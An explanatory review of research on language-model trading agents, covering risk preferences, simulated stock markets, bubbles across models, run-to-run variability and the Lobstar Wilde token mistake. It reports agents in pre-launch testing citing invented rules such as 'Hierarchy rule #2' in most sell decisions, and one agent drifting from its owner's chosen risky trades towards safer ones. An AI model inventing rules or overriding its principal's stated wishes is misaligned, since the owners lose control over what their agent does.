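A measure of an agent's risk aversion at one stake size may not apply at another. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses a standard utility function with one risk parameter, *U*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*)/(1−*r*). With a fixed *r*, the percentage discount for this kind of coin flip is the same at every size. To fit Sonnet's answers, *r* has to rise from about 0.7 at $10 to about 1.9 at $10 million. This isn't irrational, and people often become more cautious as stakes rise too. But a client who tries an agent with $1,000 and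 then gives it a retirement fund may get a more cautious trader than the trial suggested.

A model's attitude to risk can also depend on who benefits. When Mikaelson and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 that the tokens were for itself, its certainty equivalent was 9.10, but this fell to 7.98 when the tokens were for a human. Kimi K3 had a larger drop, from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change. So "grow your portfolio" and "grow the client's portfolio" might produce different trades on one model and the same trades on another.

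The researchers also tried realistic scenarios. Small changes in wording, especially adding "your goal is to maximize X", changed the model's answers a lot when the scenario left it to judge how bad a low outcome would be. The answers barely changed when the scenario spelled out a drastic consequence, such as the seizure of a bank. A mandate that gives a loss limit and states what happens at that limit may therefore produce steadier behaviour than one that says "protect the client's capital". This is an inference from hypothetical choices, which Mikaelson and colleagues caution may not predict what an agent does when it acts.

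### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL to turn into $1 million. HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his announcement on X: "Told him make no mistakes." According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash also wrote that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations, and avoid telling it what not to do.

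Strangers soon created a memecoin named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly giving small amounts of the coin to people who asked for help. On 22 February, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, saying that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent tried to send him roughly $300 worth of the memecoin but sent its entire holding, about 53 million tokens.

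SolanaFloor valued the tokens at $441,000, while the agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars in a post that ForkLog reproduces. The recipient reportedly sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, much less than either figure, probably because there weren't enough buyers.

The explanation comes from Pash himself, who wrote that the agent's software had crashed and that the restart erased the conversation in which the agent had learned about the tokens it had been given. The agent then bought a small amount of the coin to give away, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the coin's price did rise afterwards. Blockchain records can confirm the transfer and the sale, but not what the agent had in its memory.

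If Pash's account is right, the agent understood the request but got its own balance wrong. Finder, a financial comparison site, presents the case somewhat differently, as an agent misreading a plain-language instruction. The instruction "Make no mistakes" couldn't prevent the balance error because it didn't define a mistake or give the agent a check to perform. Stating the goal better wouldn't have corrected the balance either. A hard limit on transfer size would have stopped the loss whatever the agent's memory contained.

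The missing objective also explains why a trading agent was giving away money. An algorithm that maximised the value of its wallet would count every gift as a loss. Lobstar Wilde had a target of $1 million, a personality and a habit of generosity, and neither Pash nor the press reported any instruction about which should take priority.

### Written objectives leave things out too

In defence of language-driven agents, a formula does not guarantee good behaviour either. For example, the Almgren-Chriss objective omits the cost of being predictable to other traders. Lopez-Lira cites a more troubling case from Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in which simulated traders were trained by reinforcement learning to make profits. They colluded without explicit coordination because their reward did not penalise collusion. Finder reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US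 brokerage firms, has warned that a badly designed reward function could lead an AI agent to harm the investor it serves.

An objective written as a formula can still be incomplete, and a model's defaults may even supply something the client forgot, such as caution with someone else's savings. But an omission is easier to find and repair in a formula than in a natural-language mandate. An outsider can read the reward, see that it has no penalty for collusion, add one and measure the new behaviour against it. Adding "do not collude" to a mandate also changes the agent's behaviour, but the instruction has no stated weight against the others, so only testing can show how much weight the agent gives it.

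Training can also give an agent a numerical risk preference. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model's weights until its portfolio choices closely matched a risk-aversion level they had set beforehand. A client could then specify β much as Almgren and Chriss's seller specifies λ, at least for choices between portfolios with a stated return and risk. In a live market, neither is given, so the agent would still have to estimate both before β could determine its trade.

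## How well do the instructions predict the trades?

A mandate can be a good guide to an agent's trades even with no objective behind it, as long as the agent behaves as the mandate describes. If a mandate begins "You are a value investor", a reader would expect the agent to buy when the price is below fundamental value and sell when it is above. Lopez-Lira built his simulated stock market partly to check expectations like this. Other researchers have since run stricter tests, and one company has published figures on agents that traded its customers' money.

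A prediction can be right about one part of a trade and wrong about another. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026), a study of how faithfully language models reproduce the trading of 80 people, separately examines whether a trade happened, whether it was a purchase or a sale, and which asset it involved. The same split is useful for trading agents, with order size as a fourth part.

### Lopez-Lira's market

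In the standard version, eight agents trade one company's shares for 15 to 20 rounds. Each starts with $1 million and 10,000 shares. The dividend ($2.40 or $0.40 per round) and the 5% interest rate are the ones the speculator saw, so the fundamental value is again $28. Agents can't borrow money, and their dividends and interest go into a separate account that they can't use to buy shares.

The market runs in rounds because language models are too slow to trade continuously. Each round, the software shuffles the agents' submissions so that no agent always goes first. It adds new limit orders to the order book, matches market orders against each other at the current price, and then sends the rest to the order book. Some versions have a known last round, after which every share pays out $28.

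All the agents run on GPT-4o, and the mandate alone makes one a value investor and another a momentum trader, for whom "the trend is your friend". The retail trader's mandate is just "You are a retail trader", but others imply a share value. The optimist's mandate puts the chance of the high dividend at 80–90% instead of 50%. That raises the expected dividend to between $2.00 and $2.20, and dividing by the 5% interest rate gives a value of $40 to $44 per share. The same arithmetic gives $12 to $16 for the pessimist. An outsider can therefore predict that at $35 the optimist will try to buy and the value investor will try to sell.

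The software also includes rule-based algorithms for comparison. Some always take the same action (buy, sell or hold). Others follow coded versions of momentum trading or market making, so they show what a strategy does without a language model interpreting it. Lopez-Lira's published results don't include a direct comparison between these algorithms and the language-model traders, which would have been the cleanest measure of how much the model adds or changes.

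Lopez-Lira reports that agents follow their instructions even at a loss, but he gives no figure for how often they strayed. If this holds, agents are easier to predict than people in one respect. A human momentum trader may give up the strategy after a run of losses, and an outsider can't know when. An agent that carries on despite the losses is worse for the client, but its instructions still help predict its trades.

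Knowing every agent's instructions isn't enough to predict the path of the price. Lopez-Lira ran two markets with the same mix of agents (two baseline investors, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators) and no end date. In one, the price started at $14, half the fundamental value of $28, and rose towards $28. In the other, it started at $56 and stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds. He suggests that the agents correct undervaluation better than overvaluation. The mix of agents may also explain part of the difference, since two of the eight believed the share was worth at least $40 and there were no pessimists to balance them. The price also started at $56 in the market where the speculator placed its $29.50 order, but it dropped to $28 in the first round.

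### Response curves

In a running market, the price, the order book and the agent's own holdings all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them made the agent buy. Lopez-Lira therefore also tests agents on invented market states, changing one variable at a time. The resulting *response curve* plots how often and how much an agent buys or sells as that variable changes.

His variable is the ratio of the price *P* to the fundamental value *V*, written ρ = *P*/*V*. The procedure has four steps:

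1. Choose a ratio between 0.1 and 3.5, and set the price to ρ*V*. With a fundamental value of $28, prices run from $2.80 to $98.
2. Generate an order book around that price, with the same structure each time.
3. Show this market to the same type of agent several times, and collect a decision each time.
4. Record the direction, size and type of each order, along with the agent's reasoning, then repeat with another ratio.

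The share of trials that end in a purchase estimates P(buy | *m*, *s*, *h*, θ), where only the price in the market state *s* changes. The estimate is imprecise when there are few trials. For example, if an agent buys in 14 out of 20 trials at some ratio, the estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

Lopez-Lira reports that value investors tend to buy when the ratio is below 1 and sell when it is above 1. Momentum traders respond less to the ratio and more to recent price changes. Agents typically place larger orders when the price is far from their own valuation. He describes the curves in words and graphs but doesn't give the ratios at which agents switch or the percentages on either side, so his account is more useful for predicting the direction of a trade than its size.

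He doesn't discuss a curve for market makers, but their mandate implies one. It ties their orders to the current price and not to the share's value, so the curve for direction should be flat, with purchases and sales at every ratio as long as the agent has cash and shares. An agent that stopped offering to sell at a ratio of 0.5 would be acting on an opinion about value, which isn't part of its mandate.

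### What the curves can't show

Each curve shows the effect of one variable while the rest of the market is held fixed. A value investor that buys at a ratio of 0.7 with plenty of cash might not buy at the same ratio after a 40% drawdown. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 market states, and 20 trials of each would take two million calls to the model.

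Holding everything else fixed can also create states that make little sense. If the price history stays near $28 while the current price is set to $98, the agent sees a price that has more than tripled in one round. A momentum trader might buy because of the jump, and the curve would wrongly show the purchase as a response to the ratio. To test a momentum mandate properly, the tester has to vary the recent trend, which Lopez-Lira's software allows.

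The simulated share is also much easier to value than a real one, because it takes a single division. For a real company, two competent value investors may disagree about whether the ratio is 0.8 or 1.2. The curve can show that an agent acts on its valuation, but an outsider predicting its trades in real shares also has to predict that valuation.

The curves also don't show how the agent would behave in conditions outside the test, such as an empty order book or a trading halt. They describe only GPT-4o, so another model with the same mandate may have different curves.

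### When every agent's mandate is to make money

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) told all their agents to act as rational, profit-maximising participants and said that a share was always worth exactly 14 units of cash. Each market had 20 trading periods, after which every share paid out 14 units. They tested 14 models released in 2024 and 2025, and most markets had 20 agents running on the same model.

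The simplest prediction from this mandate is that shares will trade at about 14. On average, prices rose above that in the early periods and then fell back, as they often do when people play the same game. The bubble's size varied by model, from almost none to severe.

Ouyang and Sui found two human trading biases in the agents' decisions. One is the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average price they had paid. Adjusting for the agents' price forecasts reduced the difference only to 3.3 points.

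That isn't a large effect, and some of it may be sensible trading. The researchers assigned the agents' starting shares a purchase price of 14, which is also the fundamental value. For an agent that hadn't bought any more shares, a "gain" meant that the price was above 14. A trader who values the share at 14 has good reason to sell then.

The other bias is *extrapolation*, the expectation that recent price changes will continue. After a 10% price rise in the latest period, agents forecast a return over the next two periods about 3.5 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. Their forecast for the next ten periods was about 4.4 points higher. Nothing in the market justified these higher forecasts, because the share's underlying value never changed.

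These forecasts also predicted the agents' orders. Ouyang and Sui argue that the link is stronger than in human investors, who often don't act on what they expect. The model writes its forecast before its order, so the forecast is part of the text it uses to generate the order. Someone who can read the forecast may therefore predict the order better than someone who has only the mandate. But this isn't always reliable, since Lopez-Lira's speculator forecast an unchanged price and still placed an order that depended on the price rising.

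### Changing the bubble with a prompt

The researchers then tried to control the bubbles by adding instructions to every agent's prompt. They chose 20 habits of reasoning that economists have linked to bubbles and, for each habit, wrote one instruction to encourage it and another to discourage it. For example, one momentum instruction directed agents to chase price trends, and the other directed them to the fundamental value.

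Their table of results doesn't name its unit, and the text describes the numbers as scores for the agents' reasoning. But those scores run from 0 to 1, while the numbers run from about 14 to 23, so they are most likely average market prices. On that reading, the average without extra instructions was 16.96, or 21% above fundamental value. These are the results for six of the habits:

| Habit | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
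|---|---|---|
| Believing "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying in order to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15* | 14.73 |
| Herding (following the crowd) | 17.06* | 16.46* |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80* |

*Not clearly different from 16.96 at the usual 5% threshold.

Adding a few sentences that encouraged momentum trading increased the overpricing from 21% to 59%, and adding a few that discouraged it cut the overpricing to 10%. But across the 20 habits tested, the encouraging prompts had a statistically significant effect on the price, at the 5% level, for only five, and the discouraging prompts for nine.

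The results don't always match what the prompts target. Discouraging claims of private information lowered the price to 14.98, nearly the same price as when the prompt discouraged "this time is different". The discouraging prompts generally redirected agents towards fundamentals and risk control, so this shared reminder may have caused much of the drop. The price closest to 14 came from a prompt that encouraged a bias, loss aversion.

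Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such prompts in commercial trading agents. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because every agent in a market received the same added instruction and no humans took part. The results don't show how much one firm's prompt would matter in a market where everyone else trades as before.

### Do agents live up to their descriptions?

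Mandates often describe a personality and leave the agent to work out what such a trader would do. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for deciding when to change trading style.

In the experiment, 32 agents traded five US stocks at real prices over the 253 trading days of 2024. Half started as fundamental traders, who look at company accounts, and half as technical traders, who look at price patterns. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its recent profit, the average profit of the other style and the number of agents following each style. It then decided whether to switch styles.

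The descriptions combined four traits, each present in half of the agents:

- **Loss aversion** should make an agent keep its style after a loss.
- **Herding** should make it join the more popular style.
- **Wealth comparison** should make it switch when the other style has earned more.
- **Sensitivity to mispricing** should move it towards the fundamental style when prices are far from fair value.

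For each trait, the researchers scored every agent on how closely it behaved as the theory predicts, then compared the 16 agents that had the trait with the 16 that didn't. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen agent with the trait scores higher than one without it, counting ties as half. If the description makes no difference, the chance is 50%.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 72B | Rule-based agents |
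|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84%* | 79%* | 76%* | 79%* | 78%* |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68%* | 81%* |
| Wealth comparison | 68%* | 59% | 51% | 51% | 93%* |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 72%* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The rule-based agents passed all four tests, so the tests can detect these traits when present. Loss aversion was the only trait detected in every language model. The isolated successes for herding and wealth comparison both had p-values of 0.04, and if there were no real effects, an average of 0.8 out of 16 tests would still reach the 5% level by chance.

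The wording of the descriptions may be one reason for this. The loss aversion description includes the instruction to "postpone major switches and decisions" after losses, which is almost exactly the behaviour that the test measures. The herding description mentions following broad agreement and avoiding minority positions, but not changing style, so the agent has to work out how a general attitude applies to the choice it faces. Every agent also sees a reminder in the review prompt that its goal is to maximise profit, which works against joining a crowd for comfort. The prompt contains no estimate of fair value, so an agent that is supposed to care about mispricing has to estimate fair value itself.

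Li and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. But Ouyang and Sui also found that encouraging loss aversion changed the outcome and encouraging herding didn't. The two studies measured different things and share some models, so I'd treat their agreement as a hint that a trait predicts an agent's trades less well than an instruction that names the action.

### Plain-language strategies with real money

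DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin market in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gives some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe how the market's users controlled their agents. The researchers are writing about their own company's product, and their figures come from its internal logs and public blockchain records.

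Users couldn't choose individual trades. They wrote a strategy and set five sliders, each from 1 to 5. The software turned the slider settings into text in the agent's prompt, so the model had to interpret them, unlike settings in a conventional program. It interpreted them quite consistently. Agents traded on 2.8% of the occasions when the software called the model at the lowest setting for trading activity, and on 16.8% at the highest. Across the range of the trade-size slider, the typical purchase rose from about 2% of the agent's available cryptocurrency to about 95%. Both patterns held throughout, and the prompt template didn't change.

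The evidence on users' own strategies is less direct, because it concerns profit rather than whether the agent followed instructions. Users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. This is encouraging for concrete instructions, but users chose their own instructions, and those who wrote precise ones may have been better traders.

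The company's later platform offers a closer check. Its agents trade perpetual futures (contracts that track an asset's price and never expire), mostly in simulated accounts. Users can tell an agent how much leverage to use (the size of a position relative to the money behind it). *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between the leverage users named and the leverage agents chose, where 1 would mean the two always rise together.

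Agents can also treat a number as a target when it was meant as a guide or a limit. While preparing DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues added percentages to the prompt as a loose guide to how often an agent should hold back from trading. The model treated them as targets, and agents at the highest activity setting traded less often than agents at the middle one (8.3% against 10.7%). Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third, and kept trading to get back to it.

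In one round of testing before the launch, the model cited rules it had invented, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of its decisions to sell. The developers reduced this to 3% by removing legalistic language from the prompt, explaining that earlier decisions weren't precedents, and forbidding invented rules.

The position of a sentence in the prompt also affected the agents' reasoning. When the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. A user who reads only their own strategy text could not anticipate this.

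Users also cannot tell from their text what happens when it conflicts with a slider. In DX Terminal Pro, agents mostly followed the slider. At the lowest activity setting, agents traded on 3.95% of calls when their owners wrote insistent strategies and 1.51% otherwise, both far below the rate at the highest setting. On the later platform, which has the same five sliders, agents routinely followed the strategy text instead of the setting for trading frequency.

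### What a mandate leaves unpredictable

Suppose a user of the later platform writes, "Follow momentum, use 5× leverage and manage risk carefully." An outsider can easily predict the leverage, and can predict the trade's direction fairly well if they know the recent trend, though the agent still has to decide how long a trend must last to count as momentum.

"Manage risk carefully" is much harder to turn into a forecast. The platform's agents generally didn't take smaller positions in volatile markets, though many people would expect a careful trader to do so. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* sorts 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market was beforehand. Median leverage was 5× in every group, even though the most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. The share of positions that the platform forcibly closed because of losses rose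 from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

The developers also tried requiring agents to work out how far the price could move before such a forced closure. Agents that stated the distance chose the same position sizes as those that didn't. A user who wants smaller positions in volatile markets would do better to specify the reduction, and a hard limit would guarantee it.

The mandate in this example also doesn't specify which assets to trade, and the choice depends heavily on what the software displays. The software showed the agents nine assets, the top three each by price gain, price loss and trading volume. These accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had chosen at random from the available assets. The third-largest gainer, which was on the list, attracted about 1.75 times as many new positions as the fourth-largest, which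 was otherwise similar but not listed. Seeing the list would help an outsider predict the next purchase more than reading another paragraph of strategy would.

An agent's past orders may be the best guide to how much risk it will take. On this platform, stable differences between individual agents account for 60% of the variation in leverage. An outsider who has seen an agent's last 50 positions can make a reasonable guess about the leverage of the next one, even if the agent's mandate never mentions it.

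## How much do the model and chance change the result?

A record of an agent's last 50 positions helps predict the next one only if the same system is still trading. A developer can switch to another model without changing the mandate, and even the same model can answer the same question differently when asked again.

### Six models and the same requests

The less a mandate specifies, the more the choice of model matters. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same 270 requests for a trading strategy. Some requests spelled out every rule, some left out key numbers such as thresholds, and some gave only a goal. The models wrote code, which ordinary software then ran on past prices of five US shares and two cryptocurrencies. The study didn't test language-driven agents, but each model still had to fill the gaps in its instructions.

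The table shows the range between the lowest and the highest of the six models, averaged over all requests of each type:

| What the request specified | Annual return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule | 17.2–18.0% | 21.5–22.6% |
| Rules with numbers missing | 10.4–19.6% | 12.9–23.4% |
| Only a goal | 9.9–25.2% | 14.0–33.4% |

The models were nearly interchangeable when the instructions specified every rule, but given only a goal, Gemini 3 Pro produced strategies more than twice as volatile as Grok 4.1 Fast's. So if a client gives an agent only a goal, the choice of model affects how much risk the client takes.

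### Fifteen models in one market

The largest comparison of models in a single market comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. They took a market that economists had designed for human subjects in 2008 and replaced the people with language models. Six participants each advise a pension fund. In each of 50 periods, they forecast the share's price in the next period, and the software calculates the current price from their forecasts:

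price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 comes from an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the fundamental value (3 divided by 0.05). If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts therefore largely come true, although the price ends up slightly closer to 60 than the average forecast is.

Participants know the dividend and the interest rate, but not the formula or how many others are in the market. They earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. The models forecast prices instead of choosing orders, but their forecasts affect trading because a fund buys more when its adviser forecasts a higher price.

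The software rejects forecasts above 1,000, which participants discover only if they try to exceed it. This limits the price to about 955. Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Each row below describes markets with six copies of one model, with prices converted from the study's percentage deviations:

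| Participants | Markets | Average price | Average peak | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 430 | 913 | 100% |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 425 | 954 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 255 | 919 | 100% |
| *People (2008)* | 6 | 204 | 790 | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 145 | 810 | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 76 | 95 | 0% |
| OLMO3-7B-Instruct | 20 | 68 | 77 | 0% |
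| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 65 | 78 | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17 | 65 | 73 | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 61 | 67 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 61 | 61 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 60 | 66 | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 18 | 58 | 61 | 0% |

With the same instructions, the average price ranged from 58 to 430. OLMO3-7B-Think's average peak was 954, which means that nearly all its markets reached the price ceiling. Qwen3-32B was the only model that produced bubbles in some runs but not in others.

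Prices can average near 60 even when a model's agents estimate the share's value poorly. GPT-4.1's prices averaged 60, but 81% of its agents made systematically biased forecasts. Among the models without bubbles, only GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models consistently forecast at or very near the fundamental value.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model has moderate ability and extrapolates trends aggressively. Weaker models don't detect that a rise is accelerating, and stronger ones calculate the fundamental value and forecast that. This fits the table fairly well, though 15 models is a small sample for testing a theory with two conditions.

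They also ran a more direct test with Qwen3-14B, which lets the user switch off the reasoning it writes before answering. With reasoning on, the model produced a bubble in all 20 markets. With reasoning off, it produced none in 40 markets, but adding a prompt to look for accelerating trends brought bubbles back in 52% of markets. To predict a market like this one, an outsider therefore needs to know the model's settings as well as its name, because changing one setting can matter as much as replacing the model.

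Other settings mattered much less. The researchers tried three temperatures and let agents see none, two or four of their own earlier answers. Qwen3-14B still produced bubbles in 56 of 58 markets, and Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 every time.

### Why an earlier study found calmer markets

A year earlier, in *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had concluded more reassuringly that language models generally price shares close to fundamental value and show only a weak tendency to form bubbles. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each market held 20 copies of one model, which placed actual buy and sell orders over 30 rounds for a share with a fundamental value of 14.

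Market prices stayed closer to 14 with all six models than with human traders. The typical distance from 14 (the square root of the mean squared error) was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six, compared with about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets. But Henning and colleagues classify only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as closest to rational behaviour. They describe Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 as closest to human traders, with small bubbles or steadily rising prices, and Gemini 1.5 Pro as erratic, because it traded well below 14 before recovering.

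The choice of models explains part of the disagreement between Henning and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues. None of Henning and colleagues' six models was built to reason at length before answering, but all five models that produced bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' later study were. That study found no bubbles with GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off, so the two studies largely agree on models that don't reason at length.

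The prompts differed too. Henning and colleagues repeatedly told their agents that each share would convert to 14 units of cash at the end, worked through an example, and warned them about paying more than 14 near the last round. Saxena and colleagues gave their agents the dividend and the interest rate and left them to work out that the share was worth 60.

The rules of Saxena and colleagues' later market also made bubbles easier. Henning and colleagues' agents could spend only the cash they had, and any agent that overpaid for a share and still held it at the end took a loss. Saxena and colleagues' agents had no cash limit and no final payout. They were paid for accurate forecasts, so when the price is heading for 900, a forecast near 900 earns more than a forecast of 60.

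No model appears in both studies, so we can't tell from the results how much each difference between them contributed. But the final payout can't be the whole explanation. People produced large bubbles in Henning and colleagues' market even though each share paid out 14 at the end, and Ouyang and Sui found severe bubbles with some newer models in a market with the same payout.

### Mixing the models

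Saxena and colleagues then put six models in one market. Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think had always produced bubbles on their own, while Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Gemma3-27B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B never had. The researchers ran this market 50 times, and only the random sampling of the models' answers differed between runs.

A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs. In 15 runs the price hardly moved, and in the other nine it moved noticeably but not enough to count as a bubble. In six of the runs with a bubble, the large swings came only in the second half, after 25 fairly calm periods. Someone who watched only one run could have concluded with equal confidence that this market was stable or that it was dangerous, depending on the run.

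Lower temperatures didn't make the result predictable. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3, and in 7 of 17 at 0.7. However, these runs used only one combination of models. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model produced a bubble every time.

When the sixth agent in those markets was a newer model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, it began by forecasting 60, earned little among the trend-followers, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, by blending the fundamental value with the trend. Gemini 3 Flash based its forecasts on estimates of what the other participants would forecast.

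| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Qwen agents' points per period | Periods from start of bubble to peak | Periods for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the agents around it and made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than the agents around it and made the bubbles slower. So adapting to trend-followers raised volatility with only one of these two models.

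Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an unfair advantage. When asked directly, it could identify the 2008 experiment from the instructions, and during the markets it sometimes cited the price formula, which nobody had given it. GPT-5 Mini could also identify the experiment, but Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing it. A real market has no published formula to recall, so a model might not adapt as profitably there.

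### Do newer models still put instructions before profit?

Lopez-Lira concluded in 2025, from models released the year before, that agents follow their instructions even when this loses money. Gemini 3 Flash was also following its instructions when it dropped a losing approach to earn more. Its instructions were to forecast accurately and earn as much as possible, and they did not require it to rely on fundamental value.

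Henning and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question either, because its prompt made maximising total earnings the "top priority". A proper test needs an instruction that conflicts with the reward. For example, a tester could tell Gemini 3 Flash to forecast the fundamental value regardless of what it earns, place it among five trend-followers, and count the periods until it stops following the instruction.

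The evidence from newer commercial agents is mixed. Agents on the later platform in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* mostly used the leverage their owners specified. Jake Nesler's agent kept drifting from the risky trades he wanted towards safer ones, which isn't obviously an attempt to maximize profit. Lopez-Lira's conclusion therefore still stands for the models he tested, but we don't know whether it holds for newer ones. Saxena and colleagues report that some newer models can notice a failing strategy and replace it without being told to. A mandate for such a model should state whether the agent may change strategy when it is losing.

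### One Bitcoin test, repeated five times

To measure chance on its own, a tester must also keep the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this using daily Bitcoin prices from January 2025 to January 2026. Each day, each model saw the last 30 days of prices and some standard indicators, and answered buy, hold or sell. A buy put all the money into Bitcoin and a sell took all of it out, with no trading costs. They ran each model five times at a temperature of 0, where it should always pick its highest-scoring answer, and five times at 0.7.

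| Model | Agreement between two runs at 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Range of returns at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36–48% | 32–41% | about −50% to near zero |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 73% | −40% to −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 71% | −30% to +10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 68% | −40% to +10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 81% | not stated |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 88% | −20% to +5% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that models produce "completely different" sequences of trades even at a temperature of 0. This is a fair description of Gemini 3 Pro, for which at least one of the five runs disagreed with the others on 96% of days, but it overstates the problem for GPT-5.2, for which the figure was 40%.

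Still, the 88% agreement is partly due to GPT-5.2 answering "hold" about 80% of the time. Two traders choosing at random, each with an 80% chance of holding, 10% of buying and 10% of selling, would agree on 66% of days. Grok 4.1 Fast held on only 55–60% of days, so its agreement by chance would be about 44%. GPT-5.2 is about 65% of the way from chance to perfect agreement and Grok about 57%, so the difference between them is smaller than it appears in the table.

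Small disagreements between runs can lead to large differences in returns because a position lasts until the next opposite order. If one run buys on Monday and another stays in cash, they hold different positions until a later order makes them match again. DeepSeek V3.2's runs agreed on 84% of days, but one gained about 10% and another lost about 40%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models often reversed a trade soon after making it, and that adding minimum holding periods or a list of recent trades to the prompt didn't fully stop this. An executor could block the early reversals by enforcing a holding period as a hard limit.

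### Why a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A temperature of 0 removes the random sampling, but the tokens' scores can change slightly from one call to the next. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how the provider's hardware divides up the work, which can change with the number of other customers' requests it is processing.

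Zhang and colleagues mention a second source of variation in models with a *mixture-of-experts* design. These models send each token to only a few of their many internal sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones.

Suppose a model scores "buy" at 4.0001 and "hold" at 4.0000. A rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order. Most decisions aren't this close, but a model that reasons before answering chooses hundreds of words, and a change to one can change the rest of the text. If the agent saves notes for later, as Henning and colleagues' agents did in files of plans and insights, the difference carries over into later rounds.

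Two agents with the same mandate and model may not be equally reproducible, because reproducibility also depends on the *serving route*, meaning the company, hardware and software through which an agent reaches the model. Saxena and colleagues ran several open models with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the sampling. OpenAI told its customers that fixing the seed gives "(mostly) deterministic outputs", while runs on Google's service couldn't be reproduced this way.

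### Alpha Arena and the problem of one run

The company Nof1 ran a well-known contest called Alpha Arena in late 2025. According to Saxena and colleagues, Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade by themselves in real markets, with the same prompt and surrounding software. One strength of this design is that differences in profit can't be due to differences in wording. Luck could still have contributed to them, and its effect can't be measured with only one account per model.

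If all six models were equally skilled and luck alone scattered their returns with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the best account would finish on average 38 points ahead of the worst, or $3,800 on $10,000. The ranking would look decisive even though it reflected only luck. The spread in Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin test suggests that 15 points is plausible for a year.

Running several accounts per model at the same time would help separate the model's effect from chance. A tester would need about 35 accounts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two models at the usual 5% significance level.

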